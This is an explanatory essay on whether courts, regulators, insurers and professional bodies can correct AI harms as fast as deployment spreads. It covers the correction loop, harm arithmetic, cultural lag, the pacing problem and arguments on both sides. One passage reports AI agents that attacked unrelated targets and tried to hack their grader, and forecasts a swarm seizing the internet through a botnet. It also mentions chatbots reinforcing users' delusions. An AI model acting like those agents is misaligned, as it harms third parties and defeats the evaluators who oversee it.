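# The speed of AI deployment and the speed of institutional correction

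## How harms are detected and corrected, and what delay costs

Artificial intelligence (AI) products can reach millions of people within months of release. When one of them hurts somebody, regulators, courts, insurers and professional bodies such as medical associations are mainly responsible for noticing the harm, finding its cause and stopping it. They have often taken years to do this for drugs, chemicals, cars and ordinary software. Informed people disagree about whether these institutions can correct the harms of AI as fast as its spread creates them.

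Views differ on whether institutions can keep up with AI deployment. One view is that they cannot, because AI can change beyond recognition in the several years that the US Congress may need to act, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Another is that they can, because new capabilities change the world only once businesses have turned them into applications and adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), see speed limits at each stage of that process. A third is that the outcome depends on how people organise correction. To narrow the gap between deployment and correction, Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes standard reports on where companies deploy robots, with triggers that set off a public response.

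### The correction loop

In a hypothetical case, a company releases an app that answers parents' questions about children's medicines. When a parent enters a child's weight in pounds, the app occasionally treats the number as kilograms and gives 2.2 times the right dose. Some children fall ill from the overdoses. The correction loop is everything that happens from the first overdose until the fault can no longer cause another.

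Detection is hard. A parent whose child is vomiting will probably blame the infection that the medicine was for. A hospital doctor may recognise an overdose but has no particular reason to ask about an app. Detection delay is the time from the first harm to the first recognised signal that something is wrong. It ends when somebody sees a pattern. For example, a nurse at a poison helpline might notice that she has heard the same app's name five times in a month. Suppose the detection delay is five months.

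The nurse has a signal but no proof that the app is at fault, because parents also misread labels and use the wrong spoon. Attribution means establishing that a particular product or practice caused the harm. Here, someone must obtain the parents' exchanges with the app, reproduce the error and rule out these other causes.

The decision delay runs from a recognised signal to a binding decision such as a recall, a judgment or a sanction, and attribution usually takes up part of it. Under Liu's test, a delay of this kind should end when a response changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded support scheme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This test is looser than requiring a binding decision, because opening a formal review is enough. Suppose the regulator orders a recall six months after the nurse's call.

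Implementation delay is the time from that order to a change in products or conduct. The company can ship a corrected version in a day, but some parents never update their phones, and a pharmacy chain may have built the same software into its own website. With one more month allowed for implementation, the full loop takes a year.

The four institutions play different roles in detecting and correcting harm. A regulator can collect reports from a whole country and issue an order that binds every seller at once. Courts work from single cases. Lawyers for one injured child can force the company to hand over its records, which helps with attribution, and a judgment brings compensation and sets a precedent that other companies' lawyers will read. Insurers can compare claims from many policyholders, and they can raise a premium or exclude a risk without waiting for a vote or a trial. Professional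 bodies decide what counts as competent practice, so a paediatric association could tell its members to stop recommending the app and discipline those who continue.

The institutions that correct harms all depend on someone getting the facts right. In Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection of essays on law and new technology, Andrew Askland argues that in law, judges, legislators and regulators all match principles to facts, and they cannot apply a principle well to facts they misunderstand. A delay in attributing a harm can therefore hold up several institutions at once.

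### The arithmetic of delay

How much does a slow loop cost? It depends on exposure, the amount of use in which a harm could occur. Suppose the app starts with N users and the number doubles every T years, so that after t years it has N·2^(t/T) users. If harm occurs at a rate of h per user-year (one person using the app for one year), new harms arrive at a rate of h·N·2^(t/T) per year. Integrating that rate from release to time L, when correction is complete, gives the accumulated harm:

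**H(L) = h · N · (T / ln 2) · (2^(L/T) − 1)**

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The formula counts time from release rather than from the first harm, when the correction loop starts, but the difference is small when harms are this frequent.

If a system has a million users at release, that number doubles every six months, and one serious overdose occurs per 10,000 user-years, the first overdose comes within about four days on average. About 216 children suffer an overdose if correction takes one year, and about 4,540 if it takes three. If the number of users stayed at one million, the figures would be 100 and 300.

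| Growth in users | Correction after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Doubling every year | 144 | 433 | 1,010 |
| Doubling every six months | 216 | 1,080 | 4,540 |

With fast growth, tripling the delay multiplies the harm by 21, because the app would have 64 million users by the end of the third year. Just over half of the 4,540 overdoses would occur in the last six months, so cutting the three-year delay by six months would prevent about 2,300 of them. In this calculation, the number prevented is the same whether the poison helpline detects the problem six months sooner or the recall order is issued six months faster.

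Policy can also affect growth. In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Tekla Emborg distinguishes speeding up oversight from slowing the development or deployment of the technology, and considers faster oversight less controversial. In the formula, faster oversight lowers L and slower deployment raises T. In the table's worst case, lengthening the doubling time from six months to a year reduces the total to 1,010, slightly better than the 1,080 achieved by completing correction a year sooner.

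These numbers are illustrative. No product doubles forever, late adopters may use an app differently from early ones, and h can fall if parents learn to double-check the dose. The formula is most useful for comparing delays while a product is still growing quickly.

### Delays that shorten with use, and delays that do not

An exposure-limited delay lasts until people have used a system enough to reveal the harm. It shortens as deployment speeds up, because a rare fault appears sooner among ten million users than among ten thousand. A procedural delay comes from notice periods, hearings, budgets and court calendars. A ninety-day comment period, for example, stays the same length however many people download the app.

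Regulators sometimes wait on purpose. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, a feature article for actuaries, Karanai Margan describes this as a planned and constructive lag. The risks that matter for rulemaking emerge only once a technology has reached a reasonable share of its market, and a regulator who acts too early may write poor rules, or rules for a technology that doesn't last. The article treats slowness in the rulemaking process as a separate cause of delay. In ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, officials can spend months or years drafting a first proposal before they publish it, take public comments, revise the text and issue a final rule. Deliberate waiting gives regulators more information, while much of the time spent on the rulemaking process serves other purposes, such as giving affected companies a fair hearing, and some of it is wasted.

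When the number of users is growing, a fault is detected sooner, but each month of delay in fixing it does more harm. Suppose the poison helpline will recognise the pattern only after 100 children have overdosed. With a constant million users, that takes a year. If the number of users instead doubles every six months, it takes about seven and a half months. Now suppose procedures add a year before the fault is fixed. In the constant case, another 100 children overdose during that year. In the growing case, the app already has 2.4 million users when the pattern is recognised, and about 516 more children overdose. The total is 616 overdoses in the growing case, about three times the 200 in the constant case.

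That calculation assumes that someone is counting the cases and that each case is equally likely to be reported to them. Wider use produces more cases but does not by itself produce more reports. Formal models of how people learn about harm differ partly on this point.

The formula also wrongly counts every harm alike. If the app had overcharged its customers, the company could still put most of the harm right later by refunding the money with interest. But if a child has permanent liver damage, ex post control (control after harm, such as liability or recall) can at best compensate that child and protect others. Irreversible harm therefore strengthens the case for ex ante control (testing or licensing before release), provided that the testers can think of the fault in advance, which in this case would have meant trying pounds.

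Adoption can also be hard to reverse. If hospitals close their telephone advice lines because parents have switched to the app, a recall would leave parents without advice until the hospitals hire and train new staff. A regulator who knows this may hesitate to order the recall, so dependence on a product can lengthen the decision delay as well as the implementation delay.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

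The modern worry about slow institutions dates to 1922, when the American sociologist William F. Ogburn called it cultural lag. He argued that material culture (machines, buildings and goods) tends to change first, and that the laws and customs by which people adapt to it follow, sometimes many years later.

Ogburn's main test was compensation for accidents at work. Under the older law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue the employer, who could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job or had also been careless, or that a fellow worker's mistake had caused the injury. This was tolerable when people worked with hand tools and accidents were few. Ogburn judged that American industry needed a proper compensation system by sometime between 1850 and 1870 but didn't get one until about 1915, a lag of roughly 45 to 65 years.

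He also estimated how many workers had died during the lag, using much the same method as the formula above. He applied a rate of one death a year per thousand men in industrial occupations, whose number grew from 3.5 million in 1870 to more than 15 million in 1910, and arrived at 300,000 deaths over the forty years. (The formula, with a doubling time of about 19 years, gives roughly 320,000.) Compensation laws would have moved much of the financial burden off the families and given employers a reason to make the work safer, though Ogburn did not suppose they would have prevented all of these deaths.

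Some of his explanations are procedural. Most state legislatures met only every two years, often for short sessions. Others are political. The workers who needed the law were only one class, but society as a whole had to pass it. Courts struck down the early laws in Maryland and Montana, and New York's general act of 1910, as unconstitutional. But once states began to pass laws that lasted, change came quickly, and by January 1922 only six of the 48 states had no compensation act.

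The starting date is the hardest part of measuring delay to defend. Ogburn conceded that it was difficult to say when the law *should* have changed, and *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how his idea fared, records that critics attacked the idea as subjective. The same study attributes the idea's long popularity to the way it made social criticism look like objective measurement, which let scholars take sides while appearing impartial. Anyone who times the response to AI faces the same temptation. Measuring from the first harm helps somewhat, because that harm has a date, even if nobody knew of it at the time.

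In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, emphasized knowledge rather than speed. He described a dilemma in which people could still control a technology while it is young but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* says this early knowledge is lacking because a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it and scale it up.

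In Collingridge's dilemma, the correction loop cannot start until enough people have been exposed for harms to show, and by then adoption is hard to reverse. Faster institutions alone would not solve this, because even a regulator that could decide in an afternoon would have to wait for cases to appear. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's remedies, which aim to make mistakes easy to undo. He recommended making decisions that can be corrected later, keeping several technical options open, and choosing systems of many small units over a few very large ones. For the dosing app, that might mean having rival apps built on different software and keeping an advice line open.

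The US Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1986 that technological change was outpacing the legal structure, before the phrase "pacing problem" came into use. Adam Thierer, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), credits the best account of the problem to Larry Downes, who wrote in a 2009 book that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Downes had made the contrast earlier with a co-author named Mui, and a 2004 AfNOG slide, *The Law of Disruption*, quotes their version. The name comes from Arizona State University, where the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics funded what its director called "The Pacing Project". Marchant and colleagues ran the project, and their 2011 book is subtitled *The Pacing Problem*.

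Gary Marchant's chapter describes two problems. Legislators write laws as if technology stood still, and legal institutions are themselves getting slower. AI provides recent examples of the first problem. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act covered systems built for specific purposes and, as Emborg notes, did not define general-purpose AI. This left negotiators arguing over models like the one behind ChatGPT in the last weeks of 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a newer example. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now also improve a model's capabilities by using more computing power when it runs, so such a threshold may miss models it was meant to cover.

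Marchant acknowledged that law can also move too early. His example is the first wave of litigation over silicone breast implants, in which judges and juries had to rule on safety before researchers had produced adequate data. Such decisions shorten the loop by ending attribution early. The formula for accumulated harm has no term for the harm done by withdrawing a safe product.

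## The case that institutions cannot keep up

People who expect institutions to fall behind AI reason roughly as follows:

1. AI systems change substantially within months.
2. Laws, court rulings and technical standards take years, for reasons that nobody can simply remove.
3. By the time good evidence of a harm exists, people and businesses depend on the product that causes it.

They conclude that AI will cause harm faster than institutions can correct it, and that the gap will widen if AI progress speeds up. All three premises are factual claims, so evidence could overturn them. The conclusion would fail if institutions corrected harms quickly, or if new AI systems spread slowly enough for institutions to act in time.

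### Months against years

Amodei compares government to Treebeard, a wise but slow tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. An army is cutting down Treebeard's forest, but he needs a full day just to say hello to another tree. Amodei writes that in four years, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the trend lasts another year or two, and Congress can take longer than that to act.

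The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, presents a more measured version of this argument. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change while officials are still working on the rules. In February 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

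Neither comparison includes data on how long particular laws took, though Liu gives dates for one law, the EU's AI Act. The European Commission drafted it in 2021, but its main duties for high-risk systems will not take effect until December 2027, or August 2028 for some systems.

A model can improve every month without any law needing to change. A court can apply the duty of reasonable care to next year's model as easily as to this year's, whereas a rule that names a particular technique can go out of date. The difference in speed therefore matters most for detailed rules.

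Faster improvement in AI also does not guarantee faster exposure to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to adopt new capabilities slowly. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, points out that Amodei himself expects adoption to be slower than alarmed accounts suggest.

But some harms may occur without wide adoption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars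 in damage.

This is a forecast for March to September 2027. If it is right, slow adoption would offer little protection, because one system could do the damage before it had many users. Institutions that wait for the first harm before making corrections would act too late.

### Why the years are hard to compress

Some of the delay is deliberate. Amodei accepts that legislation often moves slowly for good reasons, since governments have grave powers and usually shouldn't use them hastily. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* lists the requirements a democratic government must meet before it adopts an AI system for its own use, including privacy law, legislative oversight and procurement rules. Meeting them can take months or years, but it often reveals risks that a hurried rollout would miss. She contrasts this process with China's COVID-tracking apps, whose false positives trapped millions of people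 in lockdowns without an effective way to challenge the result. The same reasoning applies when a government restricts a product, because skipping the hearing lets it act sooner but leads to more mistakes.

Other delays come from fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their final trial results. The FDA has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, which they suggest may explain the wait. That requirement could explain only about half of it, and the wait delayed a benefit rather than prolonging a harm. Still, the pandemic did not shorten this procedural delay.

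People are slow too. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think even superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) might not speed this up much. Political leaders usually serve terms of several years. Officials also need time to learn about a technology before they can make good decisions about it.

Courts have a different difficulty, because they must establish what caused a harm and who is responsible for it. Bengio and colleagues note that it can be hard to trace a harm to a specific design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application or the person who used it. A judge may have to settle both questions before deciding whether anyone owes compensation.

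The weakest part of this premise is its focus on new legislation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who observed that the commission could already be much more aggressive in enforcing rules and holding AI companies liable. If so, the delay that matters for many harms is the time an agency needs to bring a case under its existing powers. That could take much less time than Congress needs to pass a statute, but it could also take years.

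### Waiting for evidence

The third premise is a version of Collingridge's dilemma. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's side of it the evidence dilemma.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company, Anthropic, could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might misbehave autonomously, but did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. He feared that laws written then would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. A fixed list of requirements could easily lead the company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turned out to matter very little, while the list omitted some of the biggest risks.

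Anthropic first backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence of danger was undeniable and worried that policymakers were at least a year behind. On this account, waiting allowed him to propose better rules but left less time for them to be useful.

This case assumes that AI use is hard to reverse by the time institutions act, which is truer of some deployments than others. Bengio and colleagues observe that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one model can spread to every application that relies on it, and fixing it after deployment disrupts those applications. But this concentration can also help. When a company runs a model on its own servers, one repair can reach all of its customers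 at once, which is much easier than recalling a million cars. Reversal is harder when people have downloaded the model or when businesses have dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

### Measuring the lag in robotics

Liu's paper on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) comes closest to making the argument measurable. It divides governance lag into three parts.

| Lag | Starts when | Ends when | Main proposed remedy |
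|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Companies deploy the machines | The deployment and its effects on people's tasks are reliably visible | Standard reports from large deployers |
| Institutional | Someone verifies a signal | An institution begins a substantive response | Clear responsibility for each company involved, and preset triggers |
| Distributive | Effects on wages, hours or regional employment are measurable | Support reaches the affected workers or regions | Automatic adjustment funds |

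Observational lag arises because the usual statistics count robots and jobs rather than changes in tasks or working conditions. In 2024 there were 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, but that figure does not show which tasks the robots took over. In a warehouse, for example, robots might start moving goods while workers continue to pick and pack. Employment figures would not change because every worker would still have a job, even if the work became faster or the hours shorter.

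Liu proposes that large companies report each system's location and operating hours, the tasks it affects and the hours people still spend on those tasks. An official review might begin if robot operating hours rose by more than 20% within a year while worker hours in the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. He offers these thresholds as illustrations and has not tested them. Until such reports exist, governments would have to rely on rougher signs such as automation spending and notices of job cuts.

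The first two lags roughly match detection delay and decision delay. The distributive lag overlaps with them, because wages may fall before anyone has verified a signal, so adding the three would count some months twice. Liu also proposes measuring what share of deployments the reports cover. Without that figure, a government that responds within weeks to the few deployments it can see would look quick while missing most of the harm.

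This framework could test the argument, but it does not yet provide evidence for it. Liu concedes that there is little data on the deployment of general-purpose robots, and that the robots may spread slowly because buyers must pay for them, certify their safety and reorganise the workplace around them.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the main argument for expecting the gap to widen. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work done by humans. This makes little difference while AI's share is small, but once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate. They think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

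"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the events of 1925 to 2025 as if they had happened ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term asymmetric acceleration for the problem that arises when technology speeds up but people and institutional schedules do not. If everything sped up equally, institutions would not fall behind. They compare it to a century of normal change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology moved ten times as fast and a law still took three years to pass, legislators would face thirty years' worth of change between the first draft and the final vote.

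They do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall, and they expect AI advisers to help people decide better. They also accept that new technology might spread slowly through the economy, which would give institutions more time to deal with each product. Even then, new weapons could be dangerous in the hands of a few people.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

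### From slow correction to slowing AI

If correction comes too late, one remedy is to act before release. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

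Mandatory testing requires a law, which is in some tension with Amodei's complaint that laws take years. He hopes that visible risks and a public backlash have made policymakers willing to move much faster than usual. If he is right, legislation is not always as slow as the comparison with Treebeard suggests.

Other proposals would slow the technology itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* has three steps:

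- outside evaluators work inside each leading company;
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, so that society has the option to slow it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). MacAskill and Moorhouse put more weight on preparing early, for example by designing new institutions and removing obstacles to government use of AI.

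None of the three premises shows that slowing AI is worthwhile. Delay also postpones benefits, so the argument must also show that waiting prevents more harm than it causes. Amodei, for example, regards institutions as slow in dealing with both AI and medicine, but in medicine he thinks the greater danger is that patients will wait too long for good treatments. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and he wants regulators to prepare to approve AI-designed drugs faster.

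Suppose that delaying AI by one year would cause a million deaths because cures would arrive later, and that an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people. The delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the harm from waiting much higher. He considers only people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. Bostrom's own models are more elaborate, and he concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often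 worth accepting.

Much then depends on how quickly waiting reduces the risk. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping or pausing altogether, because people would lose the benefits of AI and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Unlike the three premises, this judgment is partly moral. Someone who also counts future generations will usually accept a longer delay than Bostrom's approach allows, because those generations would never exist if humanity went extinct.

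### The commercial position of company authors

Amodei runs a company that sells the technology he wants to slow. Frazier advises policymakers to take Amodei's views seriously but with healthy scepticism, since Amodei has "significant skin in the game". Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf adds that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already carries out, which would give Anthropic an advantage over competitors.

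Amodei writes that Anthropic can influence other companies more when it is ahead, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence is not worth the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. He also quotes Amodei's argument that complying with new AI laws should not protect companies from being sued, a position that runs against Anthropic's narrow interest.

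These interests hardly affect the claim that legislation takes years, which anyone can check against public records. They matter more for claims about how fast AI is improving. Rapid progress is a reason for regulation, but a company would also want investors to believe in it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have more capable systems than those they release to the public, so outsiders cannot fully check what company authors write about the next generation.

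## The case that institutions can keep up

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI helps or harms people only when they use it, and that people are slow to change how they work, especially where errors have serious consequences. They therefore think it is a mistake to compare the speed of law with the speed of AI research. On this view, institutions need to keep pace with the use of AI rather than with research.

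Some legal scholars add that many laws already apply to AI without mentioning it. Advocates of light regulation argue that correcting harms after they occur produces better rules than guessing at them beforehand. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built with those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process through which adoption spreads). Paul Ohm, a law professor, gives an example in a 2026 review for Jotwell. A company trains a better language model, someone uses it to build a legal research tool, and the tool's sellers convince many law firms to adopt it.

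Different things limit the speed of each stage. Product developers often have to learn from mistakes in the real world. The program AlphaZero could master chess within hours by playing against itself because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which more driving produced data for better software, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads.

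Diffusion can take longer still. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines, reorganise the work and train people differently.

A breakthrough in AI methods would still have to pass through these later stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if research speeds up enormously.

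Slow diffusion gives institutions time, but they may waste it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow regulation a problem even at the current pace of adoption. More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions are an important source of stability but "need serious reforms". They therefore think institutions can keep up if people reform them.

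### The brakes on high-stakes uses

The best evidence for slow diffusion comes from software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues compiled a list of about 50 such uses. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and the researchers found none that used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that testers do not foresee.

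One example is a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the test data the tool could partly rely on doctors who had already spotted the illness.

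This example also counts against the thesis. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the tool independently in 2021 and called it "widely implemented" in their study's title. Many hospitals had adopted it for life-and-death decisions before outsiders measured how badly it performed. Some dangerous uses of AI may spread quickly even if high-stakes uses spread slowly on average.

Professional rules also slow the adoption of AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey in which most doctors reported using AI for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical-device regulation discourage doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot.

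Companies can also lose money by being careless. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did best. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes, though there are too few companies to prove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media turned out differently from transport. Companies arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what users see, and regulators were slow to act. People can usually tell when a faulty car caused a crash, but researchers still disagree about which harms social media causes. Transport also had more than a century to develop safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If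 harms from the latter take a long time to trace, the delay could cancel out much of the benefit of existing safety rules.

### Chatbots bypass the organisational brakes

A hospital has to buy an AI system, test it and train staff to use it, while a teenager can start confiding in a chatbot immediately. When a company improves its chatbot, the new version can reach hundreds of millions of people at once.

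Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". They think the popular figures on rapid adoption mostly ignore what matters, which is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that instant deployment has removed a buffer. In the 1990s, people learned to use the internet gradually as computers became cheaper and more websites appeared. Now people must decide whether to use each new AI capability as soon as it arrives.

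This reply works better for economic effects than for harm. A firm may need years to reorganise around AI before its productivity rises, but a chatbot can reinforce a user's delusions without any such reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. Whether that is true depends partly on which tasks count as consequential. A company may sell a chatbot for general conversation, but the conversation becomes consequential if the user is suicidal.

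The authors acknowledge that AI companions and "AI psychosis" (delusions linked to chatbot use) surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections did not happen. They conclude that institutions should prepare to react to harms they cannot foresee, which they call resilience. Their proposals include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government.

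Some of these measures would require legislation, so they bring back the delay the argument was meant to avoid. Ohm thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience. He would rather tackle what he sees as a root cause, which is that a small number of investors profit from AI and will resist any use of it that does not increase their power.

### Laws that already apply

General legal duties apply to an AI product from its first day. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care, whatever tools they use. Consumer protection law forbids misleading advertising. Laws that bar employers from rejecting applicants because of their race still apply when employers use software to do it.

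Under these laws, the parents in the dosing example could sue the company for failing to test whether its app handled pounds correctly, without waiting for an AI statute. If the company had advertised the app as safe for children, a consumer protection agency could also take it to court.

Four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, said in their 2023 *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that their existing powers covered automated systems just as they covered other practices. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly point out that most high-risk sectors are heavily regulated with or without AI. In their view, people who call AI a "wild west" focus too narrowly on laws about AI models.

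If this is right, legislative delay matters less than it seems, but existing legal duties may still go unenforced. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her, let alone how it ranked everyone else. She would need that evidence, and probably a lawyer, to bring a case.

An agency can also stop enforcing a law that is still in force. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group without any intent to discriminate. Hiring software can easily produce this kind of discrimination. Private individuals could still sue after the order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, but victims could expect less help from the federal government.

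General duties are also vague. A duty of reasonable care does not specify how many tests a company must run, and the company may find out only when it loses a lawsuit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it is often unclear how liability law applies to AI. They compare this to the case of small drones. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules that helped both regulators and the technology, and drones then spread rapidly in the United States.

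### Does the law really lag behind?

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses questions the image of law as a runner falling behind technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she argues that many technological changes create no legal problem at all, and she sorts the problems that do arise into four types. Applied to AI, they might look like this:

- **A new activity needs its own rule.** Negligence law does not make AI developers publish their safety tests, so a government that wants them published needs a new law.
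- **Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies.** When an AI agent makes a bad purchase, it may be unclear whether the user or the developer must pay.
- **A rule covers too much or too little.** A strict rule for "automated decisions" might impose the same burden on a closely monitored system as on one that nobody watches.
- **A rule has lost its purpose.** A delivery vehicle with nobody inside does not need mirrors for a driver.

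These problems need different remedies. A court can settle how a rule applies, while a missing rule may require a legislature. The number of years a country has gone without an AI statute is therefore a poor measure of delay. Anyone who says the law is late should name the rule that ought to have changed. That can be hard to pin down, and Ogburn had the same difficulty with his starting dates.

Bennett Moses's criticism helps identify the problem more accurately, but it does not make any institution faster. A court may need years to settle a single uncertainty. Her account also implies that some gaps are real, and a gap of the first kind will stay open until somebody passes a law.

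### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, would accept many such gaps for a while. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking for approval. Governments should step in beforehand only if there is a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. Otherwise, they can deal with problems as they appear, with tools such as lawsuits and consumer protection law.

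His main reason is that officials who write rules before a product is in use have to guess at its risks. If they guess wrong, they may block something valuable without anyone noticing what was lost. On this view, some delay is useful deliberation, like the constructive lag that Margan describes.

Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of how early rules can go wrong. A law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", even though some programs decide claims and others only turn scanned forms into text. It might also hold developers of general-purpose models responsible for uses they could not have known about.

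But they do not share Thierer's general presumption against rules made in advance. They want governments to regulate new high-stakes uses, and they don't think this means choosing between regulation and innovation. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. The crash led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Correction after the fact suited this case because the harm was visible within minutes and happened on exchanges that regulators already supervised.

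Waiting does more harm when use grows quickly. In the dosing example, a second year of deliberation leads to 100 more overdoses if the number of users is constant, but 864 more if it doubles every six months. The benefits of better rules would have to outweigh that harm. Correction afterwards also works badly if the harm is irreversible or the company cannot afford to pay its victims.

Thierer's exception for serious harm covers some of these situations. But it requires a compelling case in advance, and Collingridge's dilemma is that the evidence needed to make that case often arrives late.

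### What would prove the thesis wrong?

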